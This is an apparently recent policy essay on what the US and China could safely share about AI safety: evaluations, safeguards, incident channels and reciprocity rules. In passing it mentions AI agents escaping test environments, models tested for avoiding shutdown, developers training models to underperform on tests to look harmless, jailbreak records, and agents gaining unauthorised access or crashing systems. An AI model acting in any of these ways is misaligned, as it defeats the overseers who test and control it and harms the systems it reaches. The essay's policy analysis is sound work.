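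In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train one model to predict which answers human raters prefer, then train another to write answers that the first scores highly. The steps are the same whether the raters reward caution or loyalty to a political party, so an agency could not separate the safety use from the others. The method is already public, but Western companies keep some details private, such as how they stop a cautious model from refusing harmless requests. Those details would make a Chinese chatbot both safer and more pleasant to use.

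A developer could use a cyber evaluation to train a model to hack. Such an evaluation often consists of a target with a known flaw and a program that checks whether the model's attack worked. DeepSeek's training method for R1 similarly required a problem and an automatic check on the answer, so a developer could replace the maths problems with hacking tasks. The 41 browser flaws that British and American testers used on Kimi K3 would make a small training set. Software that produced thousands of such tasks would be far more useful to a rival.

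Officials could not reliably screen interpretability research, because nobody can predict which discovery will lead to a more efficient model design. But much of this research is public, so an agency would add little to what Chinese developers can already read. Unpublished cyber tests are therefore the strongest of RAND's examples.

The size of the risk also depends on the American lead in technical safety. RAND saw such a lead in January 2025, and later tests by CAISI and Concordia support that view, since American models had better safeguards in them.

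RAND preferred less technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting, common "red lines" for dangerous AI, and lessons about running a safety institute. Even sharing knowledge about these could make Chinese AI reliable enough for riskier jobs. RAND feared, for instance, that China's armed forces might adopt systems that were safer than before but still unreliable enough to start a crisis.

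### Which areas are safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues look more closely at the technical side, which RAND would mostly avoid. Their 2025 paper on cooperation between rivals has 22 authors, two of them at RAND and none at a Chinese institution. For each area of safety research, they ask whether cooperation could:

- advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones;
- improve a rival's capabilities relative to the leader's;
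- expose secrets about something other than AI, as when a joint study of AI cyberattacks requires a country to describe its own networks;
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

The critics' complaint about relative gains applies only if a rival improves more than the leader does. The other dangers would matter even if both sides learned the same amount.

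The paper rates four areas against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

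Verification means checking a specific claim. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, verification would confirm or refute this without revealing anything else about the training. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, a later agreement on the kind of flights Eisenhower had proposed. Its members may use only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, so each country knows in advance how much the others will see. AI inspectors would be harder to limit, since anyone who enters a data centre to count chips also sees how its owner protects it. A partner could also build a backdoor into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. The paper suggests developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Many of these tools do not exist yet, and methods for proving how a language model will behave are especially immature.

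Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They get the lowest rating for every risk because they mostly record what people already know. Countries can still misuse them to gain an advantage. According to the paper, Chinese actors have promoted telecommunications standards that favour them and then applied those standards to foreign companies in China, though such misuse is the exception.

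Infrastructure covers shared software and computers for safety research. Sharing a program for running tests, such as the British institute's Inspect, reveals little. Sharing a computing cluster is riskier, because a partner could use it to develop something harmful, though the other members would be more likely to notice than if the partner used its own computers.

The main difficulty in evaluations is elicitation, the techniques testers use to find out the most a model can do. Techniques that start out in evaluations can end up in products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers still use this instruction, and developers have built it into some of their reasoning models.

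Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to share, though they don't advise against the other two. Their ratings are expert opinions rather than measurements, and they did not estimate the benefits of cooperation. Those benefits may be small for protocols, which are safe largely because they contain so little undisclosed knowledge. If both sides already know what goes into a protocol, neither will learn much from writing it. The paper also has no separate area for training methods, so the high rating in the first table rests on RAND's reasoning alone.

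*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written after an international meeting of scientists, is more optimistic. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. It lists "certain" risk evaluations among the subjects that offer little competitive edge, citing Bucknall and colleagues, who support this only in part because they rate evaluations as harder to share than protocols. The aircraft comparison also has limits, because a good test of hacking ability could help a developer train a model that hacks better, while a report on a faulty door would not help Airbus build a faster aeroplane.

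The most sensitive subjects also seem to be the most useful. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for talks by feasibility and value. Seven of the raters were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China. The other six work on AI safety or take part in Track II dialogues, talks between experts who do not represent their governments. Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), which compares American and Chinese policy documents.

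Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats and biosecurity controls on models both came near the top when Kimmel combined the two ratings. The former officials were much less hopeful about feasibility, giving only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable.

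### A test for biological weapons

Suppose a British institute tests whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The test has a method, a set of questions and a result, and a rival would value each differently.

The method is the plan of the test. The institute might give beginners a harmless laboratory task, let half of them use the model, and compare how far each group gets. It also has to decide how to get past the model's refusals and bring out its full ability. A Chinese tester would learn most from the techniques for bringing out ability, because researchers have already published the outline of such studies. The spillover also comes from these techniques, since one that gets better biology answers out of a model may also get better programming answers. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) adds that people could use them to misuse models, including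 future ones.

The test questions are the most dangerous part. Biologists might write them about steps that beginners usually get wrong, so the list shows where the obstacles are and the answer key shows how to get past them. The Chinese government has its own biologists and might learn little from this material, but a terrorist group could learn a lot, and every additional institution that holds a copy makes a leak more likely. A developer that has seen the questions can also spoil the test, for instance by training a dangerous model to answer them badly so that it looks harmless.

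The result may be just a number. Suppose beginners with an internet connection answer 40 of 200 questions correctly, and a new Chinese model answers 150. If the institute sends Beijing only those figures, Chinese officials learn that the model may need stronger safeguards, but nothing about how to make a weapon. The institute could run this test on an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Results about an unreleased model are more sensitive, because a rival can learn from them how far ahead the developer is and which model might be worth stealing.

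*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) separates these dangers into "proliferation", which means spreading knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities, and "unintended capabilities disclosure", which means accidentally revealing what one's own systems can do. In the biological test, sharing elicitation techniques mainly risks proliferation, while sharing a result mainly risks disclosure.

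An agency could therefore share results and keep the questions private. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that testers can set up secure computing environments that protect the test data, so a developer might have even a closed model tested without seeing the questions. China would learn that a model was dangerous but would get little it could misuse. But Chinese officials would have to trust the score or write their own test, and they might suspect an American or British institute of exaggerating the danger of a Chinese product.

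### Incidents, safeguards and security

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that systems for sharing incidents could also cover near misses, vulnerabilities and failures specific to AI. A joint agency could probably add the most new information about near misses, because companies have little reason to publicise accidents they avoided. The West would probably learn more than China from incident reports overall, since American companies have already described some of their failures publicly. But if Chinese companies have told the state about only a few AI incidents, Western members would learn little even from full access to the state's files.

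American officials may also have less to offer than Beijing expects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's policy 25% for sharing information with other companies and governments, partly because the policy says only that the company "may" give government agencies unredacted versions of its safety publications.

A careless exchange could even leave Western governments knowing less. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* warns that if a government institute passes on too much, companies may stop confiding in it unless the law compels them to share. Even then, the institute might not know what to ask for, and companies might become less willing to work with it on standards. This would be a disadvantage for the West of joining an agency, even if China learned nothing of value.

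Chinese developers probably have more to learn about safeguards. Determined attackers still get past many of DeepSeek's safeguards, and Anthropic's unpublished records of its own jailbreak tests would show Chinese developers which defences held.

The spillover depends on the type of safeguard. A filter that blocks dangerous requests sits outside the model and adds nothing to its ability. Training changes the model itself, and a method that taught it to tell a security team from an attacker would make it more useful as well as safer. Hugging Face needed a model that could do this when the leading commercial models blocked much of its own investigation. Developers who release weights rely on training, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without a filter. China's open-weight developers therefore most need the safeguards that have the most spillover.

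An exchange about security practices would be of limited use to either side. Bucknall and colleagues say companies have to keep their actual defences confidential, but the paper sees room for shared standards on protecting weights and for ways to check a developer's security without gaining access to the weights. Countries have already worked together on encryption standards while keeping their own secure systems. American developers have more closed models to protect and would not want to describe their defences to a country they accuse of copying their models. Even so, the West has some interest in better Chinese security, because criminals who stole an unreleased Chinese model with strong hacking abilities could use it against targets anywhere.

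### What Chinese regulators know

RAND hopes the United States could learn from China's non-technical measures, such as incident reporting, but this depends on knowledge that is not in the published rules. Chinese regulators would know which definitions confused companies, which reports arrived too late and which ones nobody read. They may not have written this down, so Western officials might have to ask them in person.

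China's safety record in other dangerous industries gives some reason to think its regulators are worth listening to. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that China has achieved "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on such measures. He called the finding puzzling. The record may not carry over to AI, because a plane crash is much harder to hide than a misbehaving software agent. Still, China probably has something to teach Western officials about safety.

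China could learn from Western regulators too, but with less need of an agency, because it can already follow American hearings and court cases.

### Would talks show Washington what China is doing?

The case for dialogue that Chow reported in July 2026 in effect reverses the critics' claim. Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint" because Americans could learn what has succeeded or failed in Chinese AI. By her account, the United States could benefit even from a meeting that produced no agreement, as long as its officials listened carefully.

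Part of what the United States might learn from a joint agency is already available, because American testers can measure what Chinese open-weight models do. A Chinese official's informal description of one of these models would add little.

Talks could reveal more about what developers don't release. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their internal models can do. This would help each government judge whether its rival is close to building something catastrophically dangerous. Model weights reveal neither fact. They also don't show which projects failed or how worried Chinese officials are about losing control of a model.

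But the Chinese side would choose what to say about these subjects. According to Kimmel, one camp of sceptics in Washington thinks Beijing has an incentive to give up little in direct talks and to draw them out so that nothing changes. Officials could also stage a disclosure. For example, a laboratory might invite foreigners to watch a prepared safety test while keeping its most capable model out of sight.

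Selective disclosure can still be informative. Siegfried Hecker and his colleagues learned a good deal about China's warheads in 1994, although his hosts did not tell him about that October's nuclear test. How much each side learns depends heavily on who attends. A diplomat with approved talking points reveals less than an engineer who has to answer technical questions, even when both are careful.

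American testing of open-weight models also helps here. If a Chinese developer says that its new model refuses to help with biological weapons, Americans can download the model and test the claim. A developer that had misled them about a released model would deserve less trust about an unreleased one. A record of honesty would be weaker evidence, because a government that wanted to deceive could tell the truth about everything outsiders can check and lie about the rest.

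Chu weakened her own case when she said that understanding China's vulnerabilities could also help the United States exploit them. Chinese officials can read this too, and it gives them the same reason to be guarded as a country that faces arms inspectors. The United States would have the same reason, since Chinese delegates would be looking for weaknesses in American models.

Beijing might talk anyway, for its own reasons. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) says its unofficial talks with Tsinghua University have continued through periods of high tension because of mutual interest rather than trust. Participants could discuss new problems before either government had settled its position. This gives each government an early idea of the other's thinking. Chu's argument is a good reason for Americans to attend meetings, but it doesn't show that they would learn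 more than the Chinese.

### Accidents that cross borders

A country can gain from an exchange in which it learns nothing if the other side becomes less likely to cause an accident that harms both. In its article on the planned talks, *The Straits Times* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on this kind of risk. He said that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

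An example with invented numbers shows how much this kind of gain could be worth. Suppose Chinese operators use ten AI systems in risky jobs, and each has a 0.2% chance a year of causing an accident that would cost the United States $100 billion. The expected American loss is about $2 billion a year. If the United States shares a safeguard that halves the chance of an accident, it reduces its own expected loss by about $1 billion a year, even though only China learned anything. The exchange is worthwhile for the United States unless the safeguard also strengthens Chinese AI in ways that cost Americans more than $1 billion a year.

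The same calculation can include RAND's worry about better brakes. If the safeguard persuades China to use twenty such systems instead of ten, the expected loss returns to $2 billion and the saving disappears. American officials would therefore need to know both how much safer the safeguard makes a model and how China is likely to use that model.

The best precedent for such sharing is the nuclear locks that the United States described to the Soviet Union, which *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines. The locks were simple to explain, and so is some AI safety knowledge. A warning that a certain training setup rewards agents for breaking out of their test environment takes one sentence, and OpenAI has published a similar one. But a complete method for making an agent reliable is harder to separate from a method for making it capable.

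Competition may limit how much a rival uses what it learns about safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people competed in a simplified race in which unsafe development could help them catch up, and those who were behind were more likely to choose it. The players were not running AI companies, so this is weak evidence about DeepSeek or OpenAI. But if real developers behave the same way, a Chinese company six months behind might ignore a safeguard that slows it down, however well American experts explained it. The most useful safeguards to share would then be those that take little time to adopt.

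Tests that developers run before release may fit that description, and they matter most for open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while its partners examined the model. If an agency had given those partners a better test for biological or cyber dangers, Americans might have gained as much safety as the Chinese without learning anything. The same test could also help a developer train a more dangerous model, so the agency's members would have to decide how much of it to share.

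## Can the rules of an exchange keep it balanced?

An exchange between the United States and China would need rules that both governments accept, and each has reasons to hold back.

### What each side fears

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the two governments met in Geneva in 2024. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". Four people who attended the meeting said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan still favours talks, and argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the intensity of the competition makes diplomacy essential.

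Before the September 2026 talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times. A CCTV post that many observers read as Beijing's terms demanded that the two sides separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition" and that the United States prove any rules would bind American companies equally. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes the post, says Washington has already done much to meet the second demand, since it has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese open-weight models.

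Beijing's suspicion is understandable. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September, less than two weeks before the talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless. But Americans have grounds for suspicion too. Xiao notes that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model.

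Individual researchers may also be cautious. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they should not have to worry that joining a technical discussion will make later travel harder. Xiao does not say which government they have more reason to fear. If engineers stay home and only approved officials travel, Western delegates will learn less, whatever the rules require. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries, which would avoid visa problems but not help a researcher whose own government disapproves.

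Some sceptics in Washington expect China to give up little and draw out the talks. They can point to earlier negotiations, such as those over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing said it was behind and won concessions that Washington later regretted. Kimmel observes that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as looking responsible or adding an item to a thin summit statement. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking but warns against enforceable limits on American companies, because other countries could use them to catch up.

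People in both capitals therefore fear rules that would slow their own companies. Rules about what members must tell each other should be easier to accept than rules about what members may build, though disclosure rules have problems too.

### Item-for-item reciprocity

The simplest rule is that a member receives one item for each item it hands over. The table applies this rule to the three invented cases used earlier to compare what each side might gain.

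| Case | West gains without the rule | China gains without the rule | Each gains with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal knowledge | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Western lead | 35 | 80 | 35 |
| China withholds | 7 | 20 | 7 |

The rule guarantees equal gains, but only by limiting the exchange to what the side with less to offer shares. When China withholds, the West loses no knowledge because of the rule, since it learns 7 things with or without it. The West loses only the safety it might have gained from a better-informed China.

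If both sides know the same amount, the West learns 20 things under strict reciprocity instead of 70. The rule would in effect penalise the West for having already published so much, which is a problem for critics who stress Western openness.

These figures assume that the rule does not change what anyone offers, but it might. Under the rule, China receives one fewer Western item for each item it withholds, whereas without the rule it loses nothing in a single round by withholding. If China wants all 20 of the West's items, it has to share 20 of its own, and the West gains 20 instead of 7. The rule has this effect only if Chinese officials want Western safety knowledge more than they fear revealing their own. If they behave as Sullivan describes, they may prefer to share less and receive less in return.

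Members would also have to agree on what counts as an item. A government could give a routine report on chatbot errors in return for a valuable cyber test. Requiring members to exchange items of the same type would make this harder, but it would also forbid the trade that might suit both sides best, in which China learns about American tests and the West learns about Chinese incidents. The reciprocal data clause in the 2024 science agreement is easier to apply because officials can count weather records.

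The Center for American Progress wants the American and Chinese governments to commit to publishing their latest research on alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and on keeping models under control. It would not require reciprocity for this research. It argues that Americans might benefit even if only they published, because Chinese models would be less likely to escape control. Americans who use Chinese open-weight models would also benefit if developers built the research into them. The Center would still have American companies guard their proprietary technology, but methods such as RLHF are hard to classify because they are used both to align models and to improve commercial products.

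### Minimum disclosure

A joint agency could instead require every member to disclose the same things, whatever the others do. For example, each member might have to share the results of dangerous-capability tests for every frontier model its companies release and report every accident above a certain size, so no member could satisfy the rules with trivial reports.

The other members still have to notice when information is missing. CAISI will know if Moonshot releases a model without sending test results, but it may never find out if an agent damages Moonshot's internal systems and nobody reports it. A duty to disclose test results could also encourage companies to run fewer tests, so the rule would have to require the tests as well.

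The US government might struggle to comply because its framework for frontier models is voluntary and companies hold most of the records. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, but a state law does not give the federal government the reports it would need for an exchange with China.

The wording of a disclosure rule matters too. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of giving companies a competitive advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. He adds that when Chinese officials call for "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting users or shielding Chinese technology from foreigners. A useful rule would refer to things both sides can check, such as the date of a model's release or the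 number of computers an agent entered.

The rules would also have to be written down, because without a text officials have little to compare later conduct with. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November about human involvement in military decisions did not appear in any written statement after their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

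### Staged release

Members could also release information in batches, sharing the next batch only after everyone has delivered the previous one. Kimmel proposes a similar approach, in which a working group starts with information that participants lose little by sharing and "ratchets up" to closer cooperation.

Suppose the West has 20 unpublished items and releases them five at a time to find out whether China will reciprocate. If China offers nothing in return for the first batch, the West stops, and China has gained five items instead of 20.

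The exchange is most vulnerable at the last batch, because a government can deliver material that reveals little on time, then stop just before its most valuable item is due, when it has nothing more to gain by cooperating. A permanent agency would have less of this problem because new models would keep leading to new tests and accidents, so no batch would clearly be the last.

Staging is also slow. Four stages of six months each would take two years, and many of the models under discussion would be obsolete by then. Critics who expect Beijing to stall would see each stage as another chance to do so. A political crisis could also interrupt the exchange. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues as well as climate talks. If the exchange stopped, small batches would at least limit how much one side had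 given without getting anything back.

### Sharing methods but not results

Under another rule, members would explain how they look for a danger but not what they found. American testers might describe how they check whether a model tries to avoid being shut down, without saying how often an unreleased OpenAI model did so. China would learn how to run the test, but not how capable or unreliable the American model is.

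This rule protects companies' secrets, but it may not balance what each side gains. It would let an American expert teach elicitation techniques, which can also improve products, while letting China withhold the results and incident records that the West would most like to see.

An agency could adjust the rule to each subject, because no single rule suits every test. For biological weapons, it is safer to share a score than the questions behind it. For shutdown tests, the general method is less dangerous to share, and the score of an unreleased model may be the sensitive part.

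### Recognising each other's tests

Another option is mutual recognition of evaluation results, which Zhou Bowen suggested in March 2026, according to AI Safety in China. If Britain and China recognised each other's tests, a Chinese developer could use a test done in Shanghai to meet a British requirement. Each government would first need to satisfy itself that the other's testers were competent and honest, so both would have to explain their methods, but they could keep their lists of unpublished attacks to themselves.

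Mutual recognition of test results could fail if each country's testers went easy on its own companies. Britain's AI Security Institute could check a Shanghai result for an open-weight model by rerunning the test, but would need the developer's help to check a closed one. The two sides would also have to name the models they tested, because a British official can't recognise a pass without knowing which model passed. Anonymous results like CAICT's would not be enough.

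For now, mutual recognition would have little practical use between the United States and China. The American framework for frontier models is voluntary and exempts Chinese open-weight ones, so a certificate from Shanghai would not replace any American test. China does require registration and testing, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. As a more modest trial, an American and a Chinese institute could test the same open-weight model and compare scores. If the scores differed, the institutes could look for the cause without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

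### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel's poll of seven former American officials and six people from AI safety or unofficial dialogues gives some idea of how hard it would be to agree on any of this. They scored each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways such talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

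The AI safety group rated nearly every topic more feasible than the former officials did, and also saw the topics as more urgent. The officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility, which presumably means above the middle of the scale.

With samples this small, one person can change the result. If one of the seven officials had rated a topic two points higher, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3, possibly enough to move the topic past the midpoint. The gap between the groups is more convincing than the ranking of any single topic because it appeared on almost every topic.

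The former officials had taken part in official dialogues that failed. People in unofficial dialogues do not speak for their governments, so they may find it easier to talk to each other. The officials' experience is probably more relevant to a joint agency, although many of their negotiations were about other subjects. The poll did not include a group of Chinese officials, whose willingness matters as much as anyone's.

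Kimmel says the governments' interests generally align on three of the leading topics: weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, and dangers from nonstate actors. If he is right, strict rules about balance matter less on these topics, since each government would want the other to be able to stop terrorists.

### Exchange without bargaining

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would act on safety for its own reasons, whatever the other did. The two countries would share some information about new dangers and ways to test for them, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for looser limits on chips.

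He judges each technique by how much it improves safety compared with capability. If a method would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This is close to the earlier calculation for accidents that cross borders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accidents involving Chinese AI cost the United States an expected $2 billion a year, and that "25% safer" means a quarter fewer accidents. Sharing the method would save Americans $500 million a year, so it is worthwhile unless making Chinese AI 2% more capable costs them more than that.

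Real cases will be harder than this example because a model has no single safety score. A method might prevent accidents while making the model more useful for cyberattacks. Where the details are too risky to share, Sheehan proposes that the experts discuss broader approaches to testing.

Writing for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander endorse Sheehan's approach and suggest regular meetings where technical experts from key government agencies would compare how they test models and reduce risks. The experts would begin with a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure, and could contact each other between meetings about urgent problems. The agenda would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models. It would also exclude pressure on China to stop releasing open-weight models, which Beijing would see as a hidden attempt to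 hold it back.

Sheehan's exchange would cover more, because he thinks Americans could also learn from how Chinese regulators register models and write technical standards. He would use unofficial dialogues for less sensitive subjects. He also expects delegates to learn from how their counterparts talk. American officials cannot simply trust a Chinese official's claim to take a danger seriously, but after a detailed discussion they can often tell whether the official has thought about it.

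Both proposals would do more to reassure Beijing than strict reciprocity would, since neither would require China to restrain its companies in exchange for information. But they offer less to a critic in Washington, because neither includes a way to deal with a delegation that attends every meeting, asks good questions and contributes almost nothing. In practice the Americans could reciprocate informally by saying less themselves. They would first have to notice the imbalance, which experts who meet regularly are more likely to do than diplomats who meet once a year.

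### Testing balance with the incident channel

The planned incident channel would be a good place to try some of these rules. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements don't cover what would happen after an alert.

How much each side has to report depends on which incidents count. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The July attack on Hugging Face would clearly count. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, Washington might not have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

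A low reporting threshold would probably produce more American reports at first, because American agents are more capable and have caused the best-known incidents. A high threshold might produce no reports for years, so nobody could tell whether the channel worked.

Triolo says both governments would also need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. China already has such rules for cybersecurity incidents, while the US government often relies on companies to report voluntarily. Lim and Kok note that the plan so far has no role for the private sector. The exchange could therefore become one-sided if American companies don't report incidents, even if US officials share everything they know.

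An alert should say what happened, which systems the agent reached, whether anyone intended it and how to stop it. It does not need to include the model's weights or working attack code. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The share of its incidents that each country reports is a better measure of balance than the number of alerts it sends. Suppose that in one year the United States sends 12 alerts and China sends 3. China may be hiding incidents, or its agents may cause fewer. Incidents that came to light in some other way, for instance through a victim or a security company, can help distinguish the two. Suppose there were ten such American incidents, of which Washington had reported eight, and four Chinese ones, of which Beijing had reported one. If these are typical, the United States reports 80% of its incidents and China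 reports 25%. That implies about 15 American incidents in total and 12 Chinese, so most of the difference in alerts comes from withholding.

Four incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and the true Chinese rate could be even lower, because a government is more likely to report what others will discover anyway. Officials could also check whether alerts arrive before the press reports the incident, and whether the sender answers follow-up questions. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing group that would agree on definitions, share information routinely and review incidents afterwards. They model the group partly on the two countries' agreement for military consultations at sea, and argue that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. The group's reviews would be a natural place to make these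 checks on alerts and follow-up.

The new channel would also work only if both governments answered calls. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the American defence secretary on a line meant for crises. Regular test calls would show whether the new channel had the same problem, though a government that answers a test call may still ignore a real one.

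The Center for American Progress suggests that Washington start by giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and letting them ask questions. This would give away little, since OpenAI has already published a long account of the attack. Chinese developers have had failures too, including agents that crashed a company's internal systems. If Beijing gave a similar briefing on one of these failures, Americans would have an early sign that both sides were sharing information.
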